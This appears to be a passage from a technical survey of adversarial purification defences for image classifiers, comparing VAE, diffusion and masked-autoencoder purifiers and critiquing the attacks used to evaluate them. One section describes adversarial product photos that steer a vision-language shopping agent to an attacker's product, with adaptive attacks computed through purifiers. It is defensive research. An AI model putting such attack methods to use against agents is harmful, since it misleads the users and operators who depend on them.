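Even if thirty randomly chosen reconstructions all matched their labels, the rate of disagreement could still be close to 10%, at 95% confidence. The definition of consistency covers every latent vector, and an adaptive attacker would look for the exceptions. Pictures of images attacked in the ordinary way cover only the latent vectors those attacks happen to reach. The printed labels are also a problem, because someone who has just read "8" under a smudged digit is more likely to see an 8. To avoid this, people would have to name the reconstructions without seeing the labels, as Qin and colleagues' participants did with attacked images.

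### Histograms and distances

Two other measurements cover more than a handful of images. Histograms of the ELBO show that attacks lower it, by increasing both the reconstruction error and the divergence from the prior, and that purification raises it again. The shifts are smaller on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the varied backgrounds in those datasets.

The ELBO histograms are much more informative for the attacked images than for the purified ones. The attack targeted only the label, and the ELBO fell as a side effect. Purification searches for the highest ELBO, so a higher value afterwards shows that the optimiser works, whether or not the label is right.

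The distances between reconstructions avoid this circularity because the purifier doesn't use the clean image. On CelebA, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the mean squared difference from the reconstructions of clean images was 416.72 for attacked images and 33.56 for purified ones. The square roots are about 20 and 6, so a typical pixel in the reconstruction was off by 20 levels after the attack and by 6 after purification, which indicates that the latent vector had moved most of the way back.

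Yang and colleagues found that the purifier's changes were somewhat correlated with the adversarial noise but clearly different from it, so the purifier was not subtracting the attack. The theorem allows this. It is unclear how many faces these two figures cover, and an average can hide failures. An average error of 33.6 could mean that nine images in ten return exactly to their clean reconstruction and the tenth keeps an error of 336.

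### When purification changes the picture

Yang and colleagues trained a version with only two latent coordinates on Fashion-MNIST so that they could plot each image's path on a plane. Most attacked images leave their class's region and return during purification, but one that they mark does not. They also show images whose meaning purification changed. Purification tries to increase the ELBO, and if the attack has moved the image closer to another class, the nearest good reconstruction may belong to that class.

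On MNIST, the attacker and the purifier may each change a pixel by up to 50/255, so the purified digit can differ from the original by up to 100/255. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand within almost the same limit, 102/255, and people assigned the edited digits a different class 88% of the time. A purifier that uses its full limit can therefore turn one digit into another. The predicted label may then match the new image, in which case comparing the label with the reconstruction would not reveal the error.

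On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the reconstructions are blurry, and Yang and colleagues say in the draft that the classifier and decoder are not strongly correlated. Attacks change the meaning of the reconstructions less often than on the simpler datasets, and the pictures show some of the cases where they do. The draft says that this model does not meet the theory's assumptions, but purification still raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.05% to 58.78%.

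If the defence works where agreement is weak, agreement can't be the whole explanation. Part of the effect may arise because any search towards smoother, more typical images disturbs a perturbation made for the classifier alone. The plain autoencoder scored 13.74% in the same test, so not every search works, but this doesn't show that agreement is the reason some do. A better test than more pictures would be to measure agreement directly on CIFAR-10 and check whether purification succeeds more often on images where the label and the reconstruction match.

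## Diffusion purifiers: full gradients and attacks that transfer

Researchers have repeatedly attacked diffusion purifiers using useful gradients computed through the whole defence, but apparently have not attacked Yang and colleagues' purifier this way. Diffusion purifiers work like a denoising autoencoder applied many times, and researchers have tested them more heavily than any other kind of purifier. DiffPure, the best-known design, scored about 71% on CIFAR-10 in 2022, about 50% in 2023 and about 42% in 2026, as attacks on the unchanged defence improved. Many simpler autoencoder defences also use random noise or a long chain of steps, the features that made DiffPure hard to attack, and most of these defences have faced only the weaker attacks.

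### Denoising in many small steps

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced DiffPure, which borrows a diffusion model, a network trained to turn pure noise into images. DiffPure starts from the input image $x'$ instead and adds a moderate amount of noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as time $t$ runs from 0 to 1. DiffPure then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

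The network that removes the noise learns almost the same task as a denoising autoencoder. Training gives it a noisy image and the time $t$, and asks it to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \xi-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since subtracting the noise from the input gives the clean image. The main differences from a denoising autoencoder are that one network handles every noise level and that the purifier calls it repeatedly. A denoiser that removes a lot of noise at once returns a blurred average of the possible clean images. Removing the noise in small steps, and adding a little fresh noise after most of them, produces one sharp image.

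DiffPure must add enough noise to mask the attack without destroying the picture. On CIFAR-10, it stops adding noise at $t=0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel value.

The paper proves that adding noise never increases the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, but it doesn't show how far the divergence falls. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, an L2 distance of 1.74. The noisy attacked image still lies about ten standard deviations from the noisy clean one along the direction of the attack. The noise hides the change at any single pixel, but a network that adds up the right combination of pixels can still detect it, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. Like a simple autoencoder, DiffPure therefore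 depends on its denoiser ignoring the attacker's pattern.

### From 71% to 51%

An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for each step, which soon fills a graphics processor's memory. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and solves a second equation that retraces the path back to the noisy image, computing the gradient along the way. Using these gradients, AutoAttack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.64% when DiffPure was placed in front of a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and to 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Both figures were about five points better than the best adversarial training without extra data at the time.

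Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the gradients computed with the adjoint method, which are exact in theory but in practice depend on how accurately the solver retraces the path. They replaced the method with a "surrogate process" that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The surrogate's gradient is also an approximation, but it worked much better in attacks.

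| Attack on DiffPure, budget 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim | 63.60% | 66.06% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | not reported |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% | 51.13% |

For the smaller classifier, changing only the gradients lowered accuracy by 27.5 points, and changing only the attack, from AutoAttack to PGD with 20 random draws per step, lowered it by 17 points. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, but it stops at the first misclassification, which a random purifier can cause by chance on an image that is usually classified correctly.

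Randomness also appeared to help more in the original evaluation than in a later one. A version of DiffPure that added no fresh noise while denoising kept 39.86% accuracy, compared with 70.64% for the random version. Lee and Kim compared a similar pair under their own attack and measured 37.15% and 44.77%, respectively. The settings differed, but most of the original gap probably arose because randomness made the original attack less effective.

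Evaluation with better gradients also showed that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers worse, whereas the original evaluation had found that it improved them. One such classifier kept 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier with a similar amount of noise. Zhou and colleagues described the same degradation for simpler pre-processors.

Under the usual L2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy hardly changed. With the smaller classifier it was 79.45%, compared with 78.58% originally. This is an easier test, because the budget is less than a third of the L2 distance that an 8/255 attack can cover. But the result suggests that DiffPure removes small perturbations, including some designed to get past it.

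### Why the identity is a poor substitute

Most earlier purifiers had been tested only against BPDA with the identity function standing in for the purifier's gradient, an approximation that suits purifiers that change images little. A diffusion purifier covers fine detail with noise and then generates new detail, so many changes to the input never reach the classifier, and BPDA uses much of its perturbation budget on them. With the same classifier, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.84% under an attack using surrogate gradients.

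Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that filters and JPEG compression left clean photographs almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers altered their structure. They also found that adversarial examples made with BPDA on one diffusion purifier fooled a system with a simple averaging filter 77.6% of the time and a system with DiffPure 15.8% of the time.

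Testing with BPDA can also fail to show which of two designs is better. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) adds guidance, which pulls the image towards the original input during denoising to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested the purifier without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity to the input.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients |
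|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves clean accuracy and, when tested with BPDA, barely reduces robustness. The better attack reveals a large loss of robustness, presumably because guidance pulls the result towards an image that already contains the perturbation.

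The same problem affects a comparison that strongly favours DiffPure over NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* tested both on detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces, under BPDA with a budget of 16/255, and reports 90.63% accuracy for DiffPure and 0.00% for NVAE. NVAE's clean accuracy of 99.43% suggests that it reproduced faces very faithfully, so the identity approximates NVAE well but DiffPure badly. NVAE is clearly a poor purifier when used this way, but the true gap is probably much smaller than 90 points.

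### Exact gradients at twice the time

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the need for an approximation. Their method, published in May 2026, uses checkpointing, an established way of saving memory when training large networks:

1. Run the purifier forwards. After each step, save the current image and the random noise, and discard the network's internal values.
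2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image.
3. Load the image saved before the last step and run that one step again with the same noise, this time keeping the internal values.
4. Pass the gradient back through the step, discard the internal values, and move to the step before.

If $D$ is one denoising step and $z_t$ its saved noise, step 4 is the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\left(\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} .$$

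The processor holds only one step's internal values at a time. The saved images need far less memory. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so 100 of them with their noise take about 2.5 megabytes. Running each step twice roughly doubles the time. An attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image this way, compared with 23 for the adjoint method and 4 for the surrogate process on the same hardware.

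A gradient is exact only for the random numbers used to compute it, and the defence will draw new ones, so Du and colleagues used EOT with 20 draws in every step of the attack. Wang and colleagues' transfer attacks on DiffPure succeeded 49.0% of the time with one draw per step, 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten. Going from five draws to ten took nine times as long.

Randomness can also inflate an attack's measured success if a tester counts the attack as successful the first time the system fails, since some failures happen by chance. Du and colleagues instead saved the attacked images, purified each one 50 more times and classified the average output. When they reran *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack that also pushes the intermediate images off course, and scored it this way, accuracy under attack was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% originally reported.

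| Purifier, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion with discrete steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based, 1,500 steps | 49.80% | 6.08% |

AutoAttack's version of PGD gave nearly the same result for DiffPure, 42.75%. When Du and colleagues ran the surrogate process on the same images, accuracy was 50.59%, so using exact gradients lowered it by about eight more points. Research in 2023 had already revealed most of the original overestimate. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell to 22% and 34% with two classifiers, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in the original paper, though the new test used only 100 images. At the L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was still 77.65%.

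The energy-based purifier is the closest of the three to the autoencoder defences that search at test time. It has a network $U$ that gives natural images low values, and it repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x)+\eta z$$

with fresh noise $z$. Kalaria and colleagues' APuDAE does much the same with reconstruction error in place of $U$. The original energy network used leaky ReLU units, which make $U$ piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of each step is then the identity, and full gradients tell an attacker no more than BPDA does. Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth units and attacked that, so the 6.08% belongs to the smooth version. The original kept 53.5% when they re-evaluated it, but a change of activation function is an unlikely source of so much real robustness.

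APuDAE doesn't have this protection, because reconstruction error is squared and so has useful second derivatives even when the network is piecewise linear. Checkpointing would work on APuDAE directly, and on Yang and colleagues' purifier once the attacker had replaced its sign function with a smooth curve. Memory is therefore no longer a good reason to leave such attacks out of an evaluation. Some newer diffusion purifiers avoid the memory problem. *NADD* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients during testing.

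### One surrogate for many purifiers

Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet's hidden autoencoders by training copies of them, so a defender may not be able to avoid full-gradient attacks by keeping the purifier secret. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues limited the attacker further, to one public purifier, often of a quite different design from the hidden one, and no queries to the real system.

Their surrogate was a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. They ran PGD through it and a ResNet-50 classifier on 500 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and then tested the attacked images on eight other purifiers, each in front of the same classifier. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with PGD on the classifier alone and PGD through an averaging filter for comparison.

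| Target | Made on classifier alone | Made through averaging filter | Made through diffusion surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
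| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The average for the diffusion surrogate is 80.4% with the undefended classifier included, 79.5% without it, and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers alone.

In the other two columns, attacks made on the classifier alone, or through a weak filter, mostly fail against diffusion purifiers. All the systems share a classifier that the attacker knows, so that knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the result. The attacker needs a surrogate that removes at least as much as the target does, because a perturbation that survives strong purification usually survives weak purification too.

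Wang and colleagues used several controls to separate shared weaknesses from damage to the image. At 16/255, their attack succeeded on every image against every purifier, but this could partly reflect damage to the images, so they chose the small budget. They also ran a targeted attack at 16/255, which had to make the system give one particular wrong label. This attack succeeded 82.3% of the time on average and 66.0% against DiffPure. Damage alone would rarely produce a chosen label, so this is strong evidence that the purifiers let through the same patterns. In a separate test, PGD examples hardly transferred between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so a shared architecture is not enough for transfer.

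Another control was to use only images that every system classified correctly before the attack. This doesn't seem to have worked as described, because accuracy on clean images with the purifiers in place was between 87.0% and 97.8% rather than 100%. Randomness could explain this for a random purifier, but not for the averaging filter, which always gives the same output. Some of the attack successes are therefore probably mistakes the systems would have made without an attack, accounting for up to 13 percentage points for the averaging filter but only about 5 for DiffPure.

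The study attacked only some of the 20 purifiers it lists. It includes SOAP and D-VAE (a variational autoencoder from 2024) as VAE purifiers but attacked neither. An autoencoder that mainly blurs might be fooled by the same images that fooled the filters, while one that reconstructs the image from a short latent vector could fail on different patterns. A transfer test would check this with little compute.

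### Purifying web pages for AI agents

Purifiers may have a practical use in protecting AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker controlled the photo of one wrong product and could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. Such changes are visible, but two people still recognised the products as well as they did in clean photos.

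The agent's model is public, so an attacker can prepare the photo in advance. The basic attack did not account for the purifier, though some of its perturbations were trained to survive compression, resizing and blur. This is usually called an oblivious attack, though Lin and colleagues call it grey-box. The attack made an undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The adaptive attack computed gradients through the purifier, using checkpointing for the diffusion models and BPDA for JPEG.

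| Purifier | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Accuracy, oblivious attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Pages attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
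| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

JPEG compression lost most of the little protection it had given. The better diffusion purifiers kept at least half their accuracy at a perturbation budget 16 times that of the transfer study. The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because in this study the attacker could alter only one photo and the right product stayed on the page.

Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results for diffusion as upper bounds, and their checks support this. The attack ran for 60 iterations and averaged only two noise draws per iteration. When they extended it to 180 iterations and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. Accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. They report no such check for the version with more noise, which has the best result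 in the table.

Purification also has to preserve what the agent needs to read. Diffusion models work at a fixed image size, and shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote over 20 random runs reduced the drop to 4.0 points.

The most useful result for a designer is that neither of two methods for adapting the noise level helped on the shop pages. SSNI estimates the right amount of noise from each image, and Divide-and-Conquer adds more where the model's attention is focused. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference, and a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI kept 75.0% under the oblivious attack, compared with SSNI's 56.7%. SSNI's estimator did not distinguish smooth perturbations from ordinary picture content,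 so SSNI added hardly any extra noise. The transferred attacks also beat SSNI more often than any other diffusion purifier.

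## Purifiers built on masked autoencoders and denoisers

Three recent purifiers return to reconstruction error with much stronger models. AMRM-Pure and MAEP use masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, and PurSAMERE looks for a nearby image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged. They report accuracies of 62% to 89% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the ranking mostly reflects how strong the attacks were. MAEP has the highest figure and was tested only against oblivious attacks. None of the three has been shown to beat the best adversarially trained classifier, which is about 75% accurate under attack.

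### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder cuts an image into small square patches, hides some of them and predicts the hidden ones from the rest. The idea comes from language models that learn by guessing missing words. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 256 patches, and a masking ratio of 0.5 hides 128 of them. The encoder receives only the visible patches. If $H$ is the set of hidden patches and $\hat x_i$ is the prediction for patch $i$, training minimises

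$$L_{\text{rec}}(x)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2 .$$

Smoothing over neighbouring pixels isn't enough for this task, because a hidden patch may have few visible neighbours. The network has to work out which other parts of the image are relevant, and it does so with a mechanism called attention. From each patch it computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$, both of length $d$, and then the weights

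$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)} .$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much patch $j$ contributes to the new description of patch $i$. In one photograph from *AMRM-Pure*, the network reconstructs a hole in a piece of tape mainly from another hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack too small to see, the network gives high weights to distant patches with different colours and shapes.

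The exponential function helps explain why attention can be so sensitive. Two patches with scores of 5 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%. If an attack moves each score by 1.25, to 3.75 and 4.25, the weights become 38% and 62%, and the less relevant patch contributes more.

### AMRM-Pure: undoing the shift in attention

An ideal purifier of this kind would change the attacked image $x'$ until its attention weights matched those of the clean image $x$:

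$$\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty\le C}\ \lVert A(x'+\Delta)-A(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The defender doesn't have the clean image, so AMRM-Pure searches for a $\Delta$ that lowers the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}(x'+\Delta)$. SOAP does the same search with a plain autoencoder instead of a masked one.

The paper justifies the substitution with a theorem that the reconstruction loss of an attacked image is at least half the clean loss, plus a multiple of the squared shift in attention, minus a constant. This bound would mean that a low loss rules out a large shift, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. One step assumes that the squared length of a sum is at least the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point in opposite directions.

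The measurements provide better support. On 150 images from three datasets, even a small attack shifted attention sharply, and the reconstruction loss followed the same trend as the attack grew. Purification reduced both the shift and the loss. But correct attention doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the classifier is a separate network that wasn't trained to be semantically consistent with the autoencoder.

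A second version of the defence partly addresses this by fine-tuning the autoencoder with the classifier's loss. If $P_\theta$ is the purifier with weights $\theta$ and $F$ is the classifier, the fine-tuning has two stages:

1. Find a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $L_{\text{cls}}\big(F(P_\theta(x+\delta)),y\big)$, starting from an image with some Gaussian noise.
2. Adjust $\theta$ to minimise the same loss on the images from stage 1.

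This is adversarial training applied to the purifier. The training examples come from attacks on the purifier and classifier together. Zhou and colleagues had found such examples important for simpler pre-processors.

### How much of the gain comes from attention?

AMRM-Pure works with two models: an ordinary masked autoencoder, and MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on partly hidden images. The paper attacked both with 200 steps of PGD through the purifier, averaging 20 random draws per step. It tested 512 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over five random seeds. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, and the L2 budget was 1, twice the usual value.

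| Purifier | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% | 60.80% |
| Masked autoencoder, search | 88.57% | 40.53% | 53.50% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 90.09% | 45.15% | 60.72% |
| MaskDiT, adding and removing noise | 91.13% | 42.99% | not reported |
| The same, fine-tuned | 90.57% | 47.57% | not reported |
| MaskDiT, search | 92.03% | 50.57% | 64.53% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | 73.57% |

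The ordinary masked autoencoder did slightly worse than DiffPure, although DiffPure used a larger classifier. Without fine-tuning, searching for a lower reconstruction loss with MaskDiT scored about 8 points higher than applying DiffPure's method with the same model. Fine-tuning added another 12 points. So the best result depends heavily on a strong image generator and on training against attacks, as well as on the search.

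Attention seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the masked autoencoder with an older convolutional network that also fills in missing regions, accuracy under attack was only 6.75%. But the two networks differ in more than attention, and the convolutional one also had lower clean accuracy, at 82.59%, so this comparison can't show that attention is the cause.

The 62.13% is also sensitive to the number of time steps. The fine-tuned MaskDiT scored 49.22% with 15 steps, 51.34% with 20, 62.13% with 25 and 58.22% with 30. Sampling error on 512 images is about two points, too small to explain the 11-point jump from 20 to 25 steps. Without fine-tuning, accuracy varied by less than three points over the same range. Some results also differ between tables. For the best version with a larger classifier, the L2 accuracy appears as 69.57%, 73.57% and 75.50% in what look like equivalent tests.

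### Which gradient did the attack use?

The paper describes its main attack as using exact gradients, and it also reports results for BPDA with 20 random draws.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients described as exact |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 78.53% | 42.20% |
| Masked autoencoder, search | 78.89% | 40.53% |
| MaskDiT, search | 83.44% | 50.57% |
| MaskDiT, search, fine-tuned | 85.41% | 62.13% |

DiffPure's 78.53% under BPDA is far above its accuracy under full gradients, both in this evaluation and in others, so the BPDA column is weak evidence of how robust any of these purifiers is. Quoting the 85.41% as the defence's robust accuracy would be a mistake.

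In the other rows, the two attacks on the ordinary masked autoencoder differ by 38 points, which is puzzling. AMRM-Pure's update uses only the sign of the gradient, so exact differentiation should give almost the same result as BPDA with the identity, as it does for SOAP. Perhaps the stronger attack replaced the sign function with something smoother, or the BPDA attack ran for fewer steps. If the stronger attack differentiated through the sign function itself, an attacker who replaced it with a smooth function might reduce the 62.13% further.

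*AMRM-Pure* also tested Square Attack and RayS, defining a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing of the defence. The fine-tuned MaskDiT kept about 93% accuracy under both, the same as on clean images. PGD lowers the defence's accuracy by 31 points, so these two attacks are too weak to be informative.

### MAEP: purifying in a single pass

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, avoid the search altogether. Their Masked AutoEncoder Purifier, MAEP, receives the visible half of an attacked image in training and has to produce the whole clean image. Let $M$ be 1 on visible pixels and 0 on hidden ones, let $\odot$ multiply two images pixel by pixel, and write $\tilde x=P(M\odot x')$ for the output. The loss is

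$$\underbrace{\lVert M\odot(x-\tilde x)\rVert_1}_{\text{purify the visible half}}+\underbrace{\lVert(1-M)\odot(x-\tilde x)\rVert_1}_{\text{predict the hidden half}} .$$

Because the L1 distance is a sum over pixels, the two parts combine into $\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_1$. MAEP is therefore a denoising autoencoder with two kinds of corruption, an attack and a mask. Gu and Rigazio trained their 2014 autoencoder on attacked images in much the same way, but without a mask.

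At test time, no part of the image is masked, and the classifier labels the output of a single pass through the purifier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack attacks only the classifier at 8/255. DISCO is an earlier purifier trained only to turn attacked images into clean ones.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| DISCO | 89.26% | 85.33% |
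| Restore both clean and attacked images | 94.74% | 82.73% |
| Predict hidden patches, then fine-tune to purify | 92.85% | 61.46% |
| MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% |

Combining the two tasks from the start worked much better than doing them in turn. On CIFAR-100, MAEP scored 73.67% on clean images and 76.22% on attacked ones. Chen and Lu suggest that a purifier trained only on attacked images learns to subtract a perturbation even when there isn't one. The perturbation may also contain information about the true class, as it may have done for Defense-VAE. Either way, higher accuracy under attack shows that the attack does not target the defended system.

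Chen and Lu say that their setting is non-adaptive, and they consider it the practical one. DiffPure's accuracy in the same setting is 87.29%, about twice its accuracy under full gradients. The comparison also favours MAEP because DiffPure never trained on adversarial examples.

An adaptive attack on MAEP would be easy to run. The purifier is one differentiable network with no test-time noise, so ordinary PGD can use its gradients directly. Even BPDA with the identity should work reasonably well, because MAEP changes clean images so little. Chen and Lu report a signal-to-noise measure of 34.8 decibels between clean ImageNet photographs and their purified versions, or a typical change of about 5/255 per value, compared with 25.5 decibels, or about 14/255, for DiffPure. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues was also a single differentiable pass trained on attacked images, and its accuracy fell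 to 0% under PGD. MAEP may do better, but its evaluation does not show this.

The evaluation does show that MAEP interferes less with ordinary images than diffusion purifiers do. When the researchers changed the colours of ImageNet photographs, diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP. A version trained only on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, with 77.84% clean accuracy and 70.62% under oblivious attacks at 4/255. This suggests that it mainly learned to recognise attack patterns, which look similar across datasets, and relies less on what the objects look like. An adaptive attacker could respond by making a different kind of pattern.

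### PurSAMERE: searching for a peak

Hoang and colleagues wanted a purifier whose robustness didn't depend on luck with random noise. With a denoiser $D$ and noise of strength $\sigma$, the expected reconstruction error that PurSAMERE minimises is

$$E_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\lVert x-D(x+\sigma\xi)\rVert^2 .$$

For small $\sigma$ and an ideal denoiser, they show that this is approximately

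$$n+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2\log p(x)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $p$ is the density of natural images. The middle term is zero wherever the density is flat, including at a valley or a saddle point. The last term adds up the curvature in every direction and is negative at a peak. Minimising the error therefore favours peaks, whereas a search that only follows the density's gradient to zero could stop elsewhere.

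For example, a one-dimensional density with two equal peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has zero slope at both peaks and at the midpoint between them. The curvature of the log-density is about $-100$ at a peak and $+525$ at the midpoint. With $\sigma=0.01$, the error is about 0.98 at a peak and 1.11 at the midpoint, so the search can distinguish a peak from the midpoint, but it can't identify which peak belongs to the right class.

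The search goes through 232 noise levels, from strong to weak. At each level it does the following:

1. Estimate the error at the current image from four noise samples.
2. Move an L2 distance of 1.5 in the direction that increases the error most, and compute the gradient there.
3. Use that gradient to update the image from where it was before step 2.
4. Project the result back to within a fixed L2 distance of the input, with valid pixel values.

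Step 2 steers the search towards broad basins rather than narrow dips. The random seeds are fixed in advance, so the same input always gives the same purified image. Hoang and colleagues trained their classifier on both original and purified images.

### Fixed noise and the attacker who knows it

The reason for fixing the noise comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, in which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows even the random numbers the defence will draw. A version that adds noise throughout the process kept 47.27% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with ten random draws. Hoang and colleagues quote 16.8% for the same purifier when the attacker knows the noise. For a version that adds noise only at the start, the corresponding figures are 42.19% and 4.98%.

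Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers are rather poor at removing perturbations and resist attacks mainly because randomness keeps the attacker away from the most effective direction. This is also why accuracy depends on how many random draws the attacker uses. DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% against one draw per step, 55.96% against ten, and 48.93% against 20 draws with 200 steps.

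Most real attackers couldn't predict the noise, so 16.8% underestimates a diffusion purifier's security in practice. The test is more useful for showing how much of the purifier's robustness comes from removing perturbations and how much comes from randomness. Liu and colleagues improved the removal by training the diffusion model on perturbations that mislead a classifier, which raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%.

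PurSAMERE's noise never changes, so an attacker with ordinary white-box access knows it. A single run per attack step is therefore enough, and EOT would add nothing. The table shows accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set at an attack budget of 8/255, for three limits on how far the purifier may move an image.

| Purification radius, L2 | Clean | PGD on classifier alone | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
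| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Hoang and colleagues compare the 69.08% with 39.16%, the best earlier result against an attacker who knows the noise. One of Liu and colleagues' purifiers achieved that earlier result with the additional training. PurSAMERE kept 67.9% against an attack with 200 smaller steps, tested on 1,000 images, and 63.9% at an L2 budget of 1.

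### Why the 30-point lead is doubtful

The attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass. According to *AMRM-Pure*, Liu and colleagues computed complete gradients through their purifier. If so, the 69.08% and 39.16% figures come from attacks of very different strength.

The 200-step comparison has the same problem. Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.2% and two other purifiers at 47.7% and 37.65%, and label the attack BPDA. *AMRM-Pure* reports the same three figures as results for exact gradients. Under BPDA, it reports 78.53% for DiffPure, higher than PurSAMERE's 67.9%. DiffPure also benefited from random noise in that test, so the higher figure doesn't show that it is the better purifier. A fair comparison would at least use the same kind of gradient for both.

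BPDA with the identity is also a poor fit for PurSAMERE. A purification radius of 3 allows a typical change of 14/255 per value, well above the attacker's 8/255, and the approximation probably gets worse as the radius grows. This could explain part of the rise in accuracy from 48.17% to 69.08%. A larger radius lowered accuracy in the other two columns of the table, so it helped only against the attack that relies on the approximation. However, the search may also need a larger radius to undo an adaptive attack, and the results so far can't distinguish the two explanations.

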